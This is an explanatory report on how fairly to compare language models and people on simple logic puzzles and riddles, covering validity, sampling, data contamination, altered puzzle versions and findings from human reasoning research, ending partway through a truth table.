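# Language models and people on simple logic puzzles: who solves what, why, and how to compare them fairly

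## What simple logic puzzles are and what one answer can show

A logic puzzle is a short problem whose statement contains everything needed to solve it. The solver has to work out what the clues imply, and outside knowledge does not help. Psychologists have long used such puzzles to study how people reason, and AI developers use them to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a model and a person try the same puzzle, sometimes the model gets it right and the person gets it wrong. How much that result shows depends first on the puzzle.

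In an ordering puzzle, the clues compare items, and the solver must find the full order or one position or relation in it. If Ann is older than Bea and Bea is older than Cal, who is the youngest? A deduction puzzle is any puzzle whose answer follows from the stated clues by logic alone. For example, if every box in the store is sealed and this box is not sealed, then this box is not in the store. The puzzle about Ann also fits this definition, so ordering puzzles like it are one kind of deduction puzzle.

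An answer "follows" when the inference behind it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. If Ann is older than Bea, then Bea is not older than Ann, because no pair of ages could make the first statement true and the second false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* contrasts this with inference that is merely likely. If every swan observed so far has been white, and Smoothy is a swan, then Smoothy is probably white but may still be black. The usual way to test validity is to look for a counterexample, a circumstance in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, since a single one shows that the inference is invalid.

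Most ordering puzzles rely on one kind of valid step, transitive inference, such as concluding that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, give an example that takes more than one such step. The first clue is that Leo is taller than Max, the second that Owen is taller than Zoe, and the third that Max is taller than Owen. It follows that Leo is taller than Zoe. The clue that connects the first two comes last, so a reader may have to go back and rebuild the chain. The inference depends on the meaning of "taller" as well as the form of the sentences, and many logicians would want the transitivity of "taller" stated as a premise before calling the argument formally valid. Puzzle-setters take that premise for granted, and anyone marking the answers should too.

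Some puzzles are indeterminate, meaning that their clues allow more than one answer. For example, suppose Ann is older than Bea, and Ann is older than Cal. Who is the youngest? It could be Bea or Cal, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined". A solver who names Bea is wrong, even if Bea turns out to be the youngest. Whether a puzzle is indeterminate also depends on the question, since the same two clues show that Ann is the oldest.

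### The apple puzzle

Five people are eating apples. A finishes before B but behind C, and D finishes before E but behind B. In what order do they finish? *An Apple a Day*, a page from the game publisher University Games, gives this puzzle and its solution. The puzzle is small enough to check every possible order for counterexamples. Without ties, five people can finish in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each clue rules out some of them.

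| Clue, taken in turn | Orders left | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 120 | nothing |
| A before B | 60 | A is somewhere ahead of B |
| A behind C | 20 | C, A and B come in that sequence, with D and E anywhere |
| D before E | 10 | the same, with D somewhere ahead of E |
| D behind B | 1 | C, A, B, D, E |

The counts are easy to check. Swapping A and B turns every order with A ahead into one with B ahead, so the first clue removes exactly half. Three people can stand in six relative orders, and the first two clues together allow only one, which leaves 120 ÷ 6 = 20. The third clue halves that to ten. These ten remaining orders correspond to the ten ways of choosing two of the five places for D and E, and D and E both come after B in only one of them.

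A solver doesn't need to list all 120 orders, because the four clues form a chain that gives the answer (C ahead of A, A of B, B of D, D of E). But the count proves that C, A, B, D, E is the only correct order. It also shows what each clue contributes. Without the clue that B is ahead of D, the puzzle is indeterminate because ten orders remain, and either B or E could finish last.

University Games gives the right order but makes a mistake in explaining it. In the printed explanation, D finished before B, but according to the clue, D finished behind B. Taken literally, that step would rule out the correct order and keep the other nine.

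### How a language model produces an answer

In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the software picks one word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the word to the text and runs the model again. If the word is "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77. In practice the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The process stops when the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response.

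A model answers a puzzle through the same loop. Jurafsky and Martin explain that answers are probable continuations of questions because the training text contains so many questions followed by answers. In later training, developers give the model multi-step tasks with a clear right answer, including logic puzzles, and adjust it towards responses that a program can verify as correct. A current model may therefore have had a lot of practice on such problems, and perhaps on the exact puzzle it is given.

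Sampling is one reason the same puzzle can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the four figures above become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, so the most likely token gains probability and the least likely ones lose it. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

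Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depended on how many requests the server was processing together. When the company rewrote the calculations to fix the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. The first difference was harmless because both phrases are true, but in a puzzle an equally small difference early on could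 change the rest of the answer.

It could do so because everything a model writes becomes input for what it writes next. A model that has written "C, A, B" can use that partial order to place D, but it can also build on a mistake, such as "D before B". The steps a model writes before or with its answer are its reasoning trace. Users once had to prompt for these traces, for instance by including worked examples in the request, but Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train models to produce them by default.

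Many models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping approaches that fail. Three details on that page matter for puzzle tests. Users cannot turn thinking off on some models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. When thinking is on, the model may still skip it for a request that looks simple, as a five-person ordering puzzle may well look. Users never see the raw trace, only a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models they must ask for the summary. Testers also cannot always control how much chance affects the answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave temperature and related settings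 out of their requests, and some values produce an error.

So "the model's answer" means one sample from a process whose settings the tester may only partly know. In this report, an item is one puzzle in a test, and a run is one answer from a model to one item, with no memory of earlier answers. The success rate is the share of a model's runs, or of people's attempts, that give the correct answer.

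### Four meanings of one claim

Taken literally, the claim that "the model solved a puzzle that a person got wrong" describes one run of the model and one attempt by the person. Establishing it requires only a puzzle with a provable answer, such as the apple puzzle, and a record of the exact wording of the question and both replies. The result shows that the model can get the puzzle right at least once and that the person can get it wrong at least once, but not which of them is better at it. If a model and a person each solve a puzzle seven times in ten, a single trial of each will still find the model right and the person wrong 21 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and the reverse just as often.

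Usually the speaker also means that the model's success rate is higher. Supporting this claim takes many observations of both the model and people. The model's answers vary enough between runs that a second try can reverse the result of the first. People's answers vary too, but a tester can't sample one person repeatedly in the same way, because the apple puzzle is no longer new to someone who has seen it. A human success rate on one item therefore normally comes from many people with one attempt each, while the model's comes from many runs of one system. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items, so a rate for university students should be labeled as theirs, not as a rate for people in general. A higher rate on the apple puzzle also doesn't establish a higher rate on ordering puzzles in general, which would take a test with many items.

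Neither a single success nor a high success rate shows that a model reasons validly, because a right answer can rest on bad steps, as it does in the printed solution to the apple puzzle. The model may have guessed, and the odds of a lucky guess depend on the question. A blind guess has a 1 in 120 chance of giving the full order of five people correctly, a 1 in 5 chance of naming who finished first, and a 1 in 2 chance of saying correctly whether C finished before B. The model may also have memorized the answer. The apple puzzle is on the web with its solution, and language models train on text from the web. Jurafsky and Martin call it data contamination when test questions get into the training data this way, and warn that scores then overstate what the model can do. The model may also be using a simpler process than deduction. Pigeons, rats and monkeys succeed at transitive inference, and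 Russin and colleagues point out that this may not require the explicit step-by-step logic that people use in syllogisms.

To gather evidence that a solver reasoned validly, a tester has to check whether each step's conclusion could be false while its premises were true. If the developer releases only a summary of the model's reasoning trace, the tester can check only the summary. The tester also needs to see whether the solver still answers correctly when the puzzle is altered. Some versions should change the puzzle so that a remembered answer no longer fits, and others should change only surface details.

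The strongest reading of the sentence is that the model has a general ability that people lack. To support the claim about the model, a tester has to show that it succeeds on many kinds of puzzle, including unfamiliar ones, and not just on rewordings of one. One person who works through the apple puzzle correctly refutes the claim that nobody has the ability. To support the weaker claim that most people lack it, a tester has to show that their wrong answers come from a missing ability and not from something more superficial.

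Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* argues that when a machine fails to behave like a person, or one creature like another, the cause may be a superficial constraint on showing the knowledge rather than a lack of it. That article deals mainly with image classification, but the point also applies to a person solving a puzzle. A reader of the apple puzzle might attach "behind B" to E instead of to D. E then finishes last and D may take any of the first four places, so four orders fit. If the reader answers "cannot be determined", the answer is wrong, but it follows validly from the clues as the reader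 understood them. Marked on the answer alone, this reader would be judged unable to do the logic. To find out otherwise, a tester would have to ask how the reader understood the clue, or give the puzzle in plainer words to someone who has not yet seen it.

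## Choosing puzzles with provable answers and altered versions

A reader can reason correctly but get the answer wrong by attaching "behind B" to the wrong person, and a model that has seen the apple puzzle on the web can answer it correctly without reasoning. A tester can prevent much of this when choosing the puzzles.

### Proving the answer

Going through all 120 apple orders proves the answer, and a short program can do the same for any small ordering puzzle. It generates every order and discards those that break a clue. If no orders remain, the clues contradict one another. If several remain, a question still has a definite answer if that answer holds in all of them.

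Dropping the clue that D finished behind B leaves ten orders. Here are four questions a tester could ask about them.

| Question | In the ten orders | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did A finish before B? | yes in all 10 | yes |
| Who finished first? | C in 6, D in 4 | cannot be determined |
| Who finished last? | B in 6, E in 4 | cannot be determined |
| Did D finish before B? | yes in 9, no in 1 | cannot be determined |

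The conclusion in the last question is not valid, because it is false in one of the ten orders (C, A, B, D, E, the solution of the original puzzle). "Yes" would still be a good guess, since it is right in the other nine.

A fair set includes some indeterminate items like these. Without them, a solver who always commits to an answer loses no points for jumping to conclusions. The instructions should offer "cannot be determined" on every item, since offering it only on the indeterminate ones would reveal which they are. The tester should also report the two kinds of item separately, because an average would hide the pattern of a solver who answered "cannot be determined" every time and so got all the indeterminate items right and all the others wrong.

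Listing every case becomes slow for larger puzzles. In the Zebra puzzle, the best-known grid puzzle, five houses stand in a row, each with a different color and an owner with a different nationality, drink, brand of cigarette and pet. The task is to work out which items belong to which house. The items in each of the five categories can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 120⁵ possible grids, about 25 billion. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) treats such puzzles as constraint satisfaction problems, in which each clue becomes a logical formula. For instance, "The dog owner drinks coffee" becomes A = B. A solver program can then rule out millions of grids at once when a partial arrangement breaks a clue. Once the program finds a solution, the tester runs it again to look for a different one. If it finds none, the solution is proven unique.

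### When the wording allows two answers

A solver program proves the answer only for the formulas that the tester typed in, and a reader may understand the puzzle's sentences differently. A popular variant of the Zebra puzzle, often credited to Einstein without evidence, asks who owns the fish. One of its clues is that "the green house is on the left of the white house". The accepted answer, the German, depends on reading "on the left of" as "immediately to the left of". *einsteins riddle* (2005), a web page about this loophole, gives a full grid that satisfies all fifteen clues if the green house can be anywhere to the left of the white house. In that grid, the green house comes first, the white house comes last and the Norwegian owns the fish.

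The looser reading allows seven grids. The Norwegian lives in the first house, next to the blue one, so the second house is blue. The owner of the middle house drinks milk and the owner of the green house drinks coffee, so the green house isn't in the middle. It can't be last either, because the white house is somewhere to its right. The green house must therefore be first or fourth. If it is fourth, the white house is fifth and the other clues lead to the accepted grid. If it is first, six more grids fit. The German owns the fish in three of the seven grids, the Dane in three and the Norwegian in one. So a solver who reads the clue loosely and answers "cannot be determined" has reasoned correctly, but is marked wrong if the answer key accepts only the German.

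The puzzle's usual form also never states that anyone owns a fish. In a 2001 discussion on a mailing list for Python programmers, one contributor suggested the cautious answer "if anyone owns a fish, it must be the German". Miller (2001), in *Einstein's Riddle*, replied that the puzzle is much more interesting if the reader assumes that one of the owners has the fish. That assumption is fine when people solve the puzzle for fun, but a test should state it in the text. The copy that Beyer and Reed used does so by listing the five pets, including the fish, though it keeps the wording "on the left of".

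Rewriting a puzzle can also introduce an ambiguity. In the original Zebra puzzle, the green house is "immediately to the right" of the ivory house. Beyer and Reed dropped the word "immediately" when they put the clues into uniform sentences for their tests. If "to the right" can mean anywhere to the right, the puzzle has a second solution, in which the houses run ivory, blue, red, green, yellow from left to right and the zebra belongs to the Ukrainian instead of the Japanese. Beyer and Reed examined wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT models by hand and attributed 28 per cent to misread placement clues, including cases where the model took "to the right" as "somewhere to the right". Their prompt did not specify which reading they intended, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

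Trial answers are a good way to find such problems. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tried them on models. Whenever a model gave a logically valid answer they had not intended, they revised the wording. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended versions to narrow the possible answers, for example by offering three candidates. A tester comparing models with people should collect trial answers from people as well, because they may misread different sentences than models do.

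Faulty items can also hide a model's real errors. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers tend to retire a benchmark once models score high on it, and to blame the remaining errors on mistakes in the answer key. The paper introduces "platinum" benchmarks, cleaned of wrong labels and ambiguous questions so that a perfect score is possible. Some of the remaining errors turned out to be real failures by the models.

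### Remembered answers

Leaving out famous puzzles lowers the risk that a model has memorized the answers, but testers often publish their own puzzles, and later models may train on them.

Testers can use altered versions to check whether a model is relying on memory. In the apple puzzle, a tester could give the five people new names and turn the meal into a boat race. The logic would stay the same, but "C, A, B, D, E" would no longer be an answer. The tester could instead replace the clue that D finished behind B with the clue that E finished ahead of C. The only possible order would then be D, E, C, A, B, so a model that repeats the published solution would be wrong. Each altered version needs its own proof, because a small change in a clue can add solutions or remove them all.

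A model may do worse on the altered version of a puzzle because it memorized the original, or because the altered version is harder or less clear. Testing people on both versions helps separate these explanations, since a harder or less clear puzzle should lower their scores too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that leading models were close to perfect on the 25 original puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones, where people outperformed them.

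### The Riddle Riddle study

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested models and people on original and altered versions of the same riddles. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because the horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is just that Monday comes after Sunday. The researchers call the altered items "riddle riddles" because they look like riddles but need only a literal reading.

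Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, for a total of 5,400 runs. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and no model ran in thinking mode. The human baseline came from 100 adults in Princeton University's participant pool. Each wrote answers to six items on paper, three genuine riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

On average, the models solved 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. People solved 50.5 per cent of the genuine riddles and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. Since people found the altered riddles easier, the models' drop can't be due to those riddles being harder for everyone. The table gives the success rates in per cent, and its last column comes from a separate test of memory.

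| Model or group | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
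| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

For the memory test, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of the words of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40 per cent after a pilot, because 20 per cent often left it unclear which riddle was meant, and after 60 per cent, much of what remained was a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models completed the riddle about an echo that speaks without a mouth, but there were others that no model could complete.

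Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because it covers only nine models and a more capable model might be better at both. A second analysis gives stronger evidence. The better a model recalled a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Each standard deviation of extra recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the genuine riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. A 50 per cent chance of success would therefore rise to about 59 per cent on the genuine riddle and fall to about 43 per cent on the altered one. Greater general ability would not explain why better recall goes with worse results on the altered riddle, which is the easier of the two.

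But a model can remember a riddle and still avoid the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved 86 per cent of the altered ones, compared with 34.6 per cent for Opus. It also did better than people on both kinds of item. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models and people fail in opposite directions, which is true of the averages and of the other eight models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped by only ten points, and its results don't fit the idea that language models in general can't tell a riddle from a plain question.

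The researchers also classified the reasoning behind each answer as literal or inventive. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8 per cent came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Of people's errors on genuine riddles, 57.6 per cent came from reading the riddle literally. People also adjusted their reasoning more to the type of riddle, using inventive reasoning on 63.3 per cent of the genuine riddles and 11.6 per cent of the altered ones, compared with 82.7 and 49.7 per cent for the models.

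The scoring made a large difference to one of these results. The researchers had planned to accept only one standard answer per item, but then found other valid answers in the responses. For example, three girls can stay dry under one umbrella because it isn't raining, which is the standard answer, or because the umbrella is big. People solved only 36.7 per cent of the genuine riddles under the strict key, but 50.5 per cent under the permissive key, which all the figures above use. Their score on the altered riddles rose only from 77.4 to 80.5 per cent. The models did worse on the altered riddles under either key, so the main finding doesn't depend on this choice.

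Even the permissive key omits some valid answers. In one altered riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish, and one of them says there is enough for one each. The key explains this with four people, but doesn't list the possibility that a grandfather, a father and a son could have one each, with a fish left over. Other altered items are open questions, such as what has keys and can open locks. Most of these riddles don't have provable answers like the apple puzzle's, and the study provides little evidence of how well either group makes deductions.

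The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they had probably seen in training. They excluded only eight of 600 human attempts, so including those would barely change the human score. The larger problem is that the 84.9 per cent mixes remembered answers with newly worked-out ones. The study also doesn't show whether thinking mode would have helped the models notice the missing trick, or how newer models would do.

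### The Alice in Wonderland problem

A riddle and its altered version need different kinds of thinking, but a tester can also keep the reasoning the same and change only the details. For example, suppose Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Each choice of N and M, with N at least 1, gives a new puzzle that is solved the same way, so a solver who understands one version should be able to solve them all.

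*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of the time on four versions of its puzzle, with at least 30 runs for each combination of version and prompt. Most models succeeded in fewer than a fifth of their runs, and many never succeeded. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates for the best three models of 59 per cent for GPT-4o, 51 for Claude 3 Opus and 48 for GPT-4.

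These averages hide large differences between the versions. When Alice had four brothers and one sister, GPT-4 was right in nearly all of its 60 runs. When she had four sisters and one brother, it was almost always wrong. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Easier questions about the same kind of family also ruled out some simpler causes. Even models that had scored near zero on the original question did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1. They could evidently count Alice among the girls but failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

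The versions share a template but differ in word order as well as numbers, with two mentioning the brothers first and two the sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues had noticed in early trials that both differences seemed to affect the results. They also assumed that all the siblings share the same parents, which a careful reader might question. They describe the problem as easy for adults and probably for many children, but they tested only models. Testing people on each version would show whether the difficulty stays the same.

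A puzzle can lose its value as a test soon after it is published. Nezhurina and colleagues released the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June, solved all four versions almost every time. But it did badly on a similar problem that they had not yet published, in which the solver is told how many sisters Alice has and how many brothers her brother Bob has, and must work out how many brothers Alice has. The researchers suspected that the original problem had got into the model's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples made from the original template. Its success rate rose from near zero to near 100 per cent on most of the original versions, but it still did poorly on the similar problem. So training on a template can produce the pattern, though this doesn't prove that it happened with Claude,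 which came out only about a month after the problem did.

The researchers switched to newer problems for reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning traces. One problem replaces the siblings with male and female friends and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. This removes the kind of gap found in the family version, and the answer is still M + 1. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones. Averaged over this and two harder problems, the largest ordinary models scored well below 20 per cent, while o3-mini and o1-preview, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, scored above 70. But the open reasoning models' scores still varied widely between versions of the friends problem. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports the same for distilled models, which learn from the reasoning traces of a stronger model.

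Some models that scored well on harder tests did much worse on these puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, but 59 per cent of the friends problems. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it solved 94 per cent of MATH-500 and 0.3 per cent of the friends problems. The model o1-preview, which was close to perfect on several of the problems, was less consistent on a harder one about two circles of colleagues who share one member. It solved one version less than 60 per cent of the time and another, which differed by a single number, more than 80 per cent of the time.

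All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't measure how often current models fail. They do show why one version of a puzzle isn't enough. A tester who tried GPT-4 only on the family with four brothers and one sister would have concluded that it could solve the problem, but would have concluded the opposite after trying only the family with four sisters and one brother.

### Zebra puzzles in unfamiliar words

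Beyer and Reed applied the same idea to the Zebra puzzle and its Einstein variant, which both appear with their solutions on many websites. They turned the clues into logical formulas and then back into English, usually with different content. They made 19 new versions of each puzzle with the same logical structure. One keeps the original items and only makes the sentences uniform. Fifteen replace one to five categories, so that drinks might become hobbies. The last three keep the categories but replace every item, such as yellow with azure.

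The models had to fill in the whole grid, and their score was the share of the 25 cells that they got right. A model could score 80 per cent without solving any puzzle completely. Random placement would score 20 per cent on average, because each item has a one in five chance of landing in the right place.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the Einstein puzzle in its usual wording. As Beyer and Reed replaced more of the content, their scores fell, ending close to 20 per cent when nothing familiar remained. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two categories replaced and then declined. In partly altered puzzles, it filled in the unaltered rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the altered ones. A model that deduced the whole grid from the clues should not do better on the familiar rows, since all the rows depend on the same chain of reasoning.

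Memory of the exact text can't be the whole explanation, however, because most of the models did better on the Zebra puzzle with the uniform sentences than with the wording found on the web. Beyer and Reed suggest that the original's many passive sentences may have made it harder. Some of the drop may also come from the ambiguity left by the lost word "immediately". A model that recognizes the puzzle can fall back on the well-known grid, which fits the intended reading of "to the right of". With unfamiliar items, it has to interpret the phrase and may use the looser reading. Repeating the experiment with "immediately" restored would show how much of the drop comes from this ambiguity. More than three versions of each kind would also help, as would some human solvers, who might find a puzzle about hobbies and birthdays no harder than one about zebras.

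### How the choice of items can decide the result

Altered versions expose a model's reliance on memorized answers, but they can also introduce bias, because people often write them to make models fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind study that includes trivial versions of famous puzzles, instructed its puzzle writers to check that large models still got the altered puzzle wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues likewise set out to find a simple problem that models would fail. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the easy puzzles that models solved.

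Suppose a writer drafts 100 easy puzzles, and a model and a typical person each have a 90 per cent chance of solving any one of them. The writer tries each puzzle on the model once and keeps the ten or so that it fails. On those ten, the model's recorded score is zero and people would score about 90 per cent, although the two are equally good. If the failures were bad luck, the model would also score about 90 per cent when tested on those puzzles again. If something about the puzzles makes them hard for the model, its score would stay low and the writer would have found a real weakness, but the model might still match or beat people on the other 90.

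The opposite bias favors the models. Riddles and brainteasers become popular partly because they fool people, so a set of them overrepresents problems that people get wrong. People solved only half of the genuine riddles that Fascendini and colleagues took from the internet. Solutions to popular puzzles are also easy to find online, so the items that people find hardest may be the ones that models have memorized best.

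In the Riddle Riddle results, who leads depends on the mix of items. Half of the items were genuine riddles and half were altered, and the models averaged 67.9 per cent overall, close to people's 65.8 per cent. The models would have led by 34 points on genuine riddles alone, and people would have led by 30 on altered ones alone. The two would tie if genuine riddles made up about 46 per cent of the items. A tester could therefore produce either ranking by adding more items of one kind, even if every existing answer stayed the same. No natural proportion of trick questions to plain ones makes either ranking the correct one.

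To avoid choosing items by their results, a tester can decide in advance what kinds of puzzle the test should cover and then draw items by a fixed rule. For the apple puzzle, the rule might be to take random sets of "before" and "behind" clues about five people, with a fixed share of the sets being indeterminate. The second part of Beyer and Reed's benchmark works roughly this way. They used a program to generate 4,250 new grid puzzles in 42 sizes and 12 levels of clue difficulty, with ten puzzles for each combination of size and level.

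An overall score still depends on which puzzles the test includes. The best model that Beyer and Reed tested on these puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B, placed 96 per cent of the items correctly in the smallest grids, which have one category and two items. In grids with seven categories of seven items, it placed 19 per cent correctly, only slightly above the 14 per cent expected from guessing. A test of mostly small grids would make the model look far more capable than a test of mostly large ones, so results for each size are more useful than a single average.

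## Where people go wrong on short deductions

The people in the Riddle Riddle study solved about half of the genuine riddles, but few of those riddles have provable answers. For about a century, psychologists have studied how people handle short deductions. People do well on some of these problems and very badly on others that look no harder.

### Ordering three items

The smallest ordering puzzles have two clues and three items, such as "Ann is older than Bea, and Bea is older than Cal." Psychologists call them three-term series problems. Adults usually solve them, so experimenters often measure how long people take as well as how many errors they make.

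Small changes in wording can make a deduction easier or harder for people. In 1969 the psychologist Herbert Clark reported that people reason more easily with words such as "taller" and "better" than with "shorter" and "worse". He thought this was because "taller" is the more neutral word of its pair. Asking how short someone is suggests that they are short, while asking how tall they are suggests nothing about their height. People also do better when the question uses the same term as the clues. If both clues say who is younger than whom, "Who is youngest?" is easier than "Who is oldest?", even though the same order answers both questions.

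The order of the clues matters too. Janellen Huttenlocher proposed in 1968 that people imagine the items in a row and add each new one to those already there. This is easy when each clue shares an item with an earlier one, but otherwise the reader has to remember two separate pieces until a later clue joins them. Kate Ehrlich and Philip Johnson-Laird found in 1982 that people did worse on descriptions with such a break. In the apple puzzle, for example, the clues about A, B and C connect at once, but "D finishes before E" has no link to them until the reader learns that D is behind B.

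### Clues that fit several arrangements

Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne developed the idea of an imagined arrangement into a general theory of deduction. In their theory, a mental model represents one situation in which the clues are true. People build a model, read a conclusion off it and, if they are careful, look for another model in which the clues hold but the conclusion fails. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) describes these models as small imagined worlds with a few individuals in them. People build them using rules of thumb, and make errors when those rules lead to the wrong answer.

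Other psychologists, including Lance Rips and Martin Braine, argued that people apply mental rules of inference instead. One rule might be that if X is left of Y and Y is left of Z, then X is left of Z. On this account, a problem is hard when solving it takes many steps or difficult ones, no matter how many arrangements fit the clues.

In 1989, Byrne and Johnson-Laird tested the two accounts with problems about objects on a tabletop. The table below shows the kind of contrast they used.

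| | Problem with one layout | Problem with two layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Clues about the back row | The cup is right of the plate. The spoon is left of the plate. | The plate is right of the cup. The spoon is left of the plate. |
| Possible back rows | spoon, plate, cup | spoon, cup, plate; or cup, spoon, plate |
| Clues about the front row | The knife is in front of the spoon. The fork is in front of the cup. | The knife is in front of the spoon. The fork is in front of the plate. |
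| Where is the knife? | left of the fork | left of the fork in both layouts |

If people use rules, the one-layout problem should be harder because they have to combine two clues to work out that the spoon is left of the cup, whereas in the two-layout problem a single clue places the spoon left of the plate. If people use models, the two-layout problem should be harder because they have to keep track of both layouts. People made more errors on the two-layout problems.

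Rips objected that the clue about the plate and the cup in the two-layout problem is unnecessary and may have distracted people. Walter Schaeken and colleagues later added an unnecessary clue to one-layout problems as well, and the problems with several layouts were still harder. This result supports the mental-model account of spatial and ordering problems, but it doesn't show that people never use rules. A practiced solver might notice that the clue about the cup is unnecessary, ignore it, and never consider the second layout.

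Suppose the fork is in front of the cup in the two-layout problem. The knife is then left of the fork in one layout and right of it in the other, so the puzzle is indeterminate. People do especially badly on problems like this, as the theory predicts, because they can always read an answer off the first model they build. The same can happen in the apple puzzle without the clue that D finished behind B. The order C, A, B, D, E fits all the remaining clues, so a person who imagines it will say that E finished last unless they also find an order in which B did.

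### The married-person problem

People can also make the opposite mistake and answer "cannot be determined" when the clues settle the question. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

The clues don't include whether Anne is married, but she either is or isn't. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. A married person is looking at an unmarried one in both cases, so the answer "yes" follows from the clues, even though they don't determine which pair makes it true.

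The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (Cresswell and Speelman, 2020) cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's report that over 80 per cent of people choose "cannot be determined". That leaves fewer than 20 per cent who could be right, whereas random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Most people are therefore not guessing. They notice that a fact about Anne is missing and conclude that the question cannot be answered.

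Stanovich calls this the lazy answer. According to University of Toronto Magazine, he thinks most people could solve the problem if someone told them to consider all the possibilities. If so, the 80 per cent measures how many people don't check both cases unprompted, not how many can't. The answer options probably contribute too. If people had to choose between "yes" and "no", the most tempting wrong answer would be gone, and some might consider both the case where Anne is married and the case where she isn't.

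### An illusory inference

Johnson-Laird and his colleagues call a conclusion an "illusory inference" when it seems obviously right to most people but doesn't follow. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about card players. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. The illusory inference is that Mary has an ace.

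The conclusion doesn't follow, but 60 per cent of people in the data that Richardson and colleagues cite accept it. A truth table lists the possible combinations and shows which fit the clues. Sally has a king, so "some other player has a king" is already true and only two facts can still vary.

| Mary has an ace | John has a queen and another player has a jack | Do the clues hold? |
|---|---|---|
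| yes | yes | only if "or else" allows both halves to be true |
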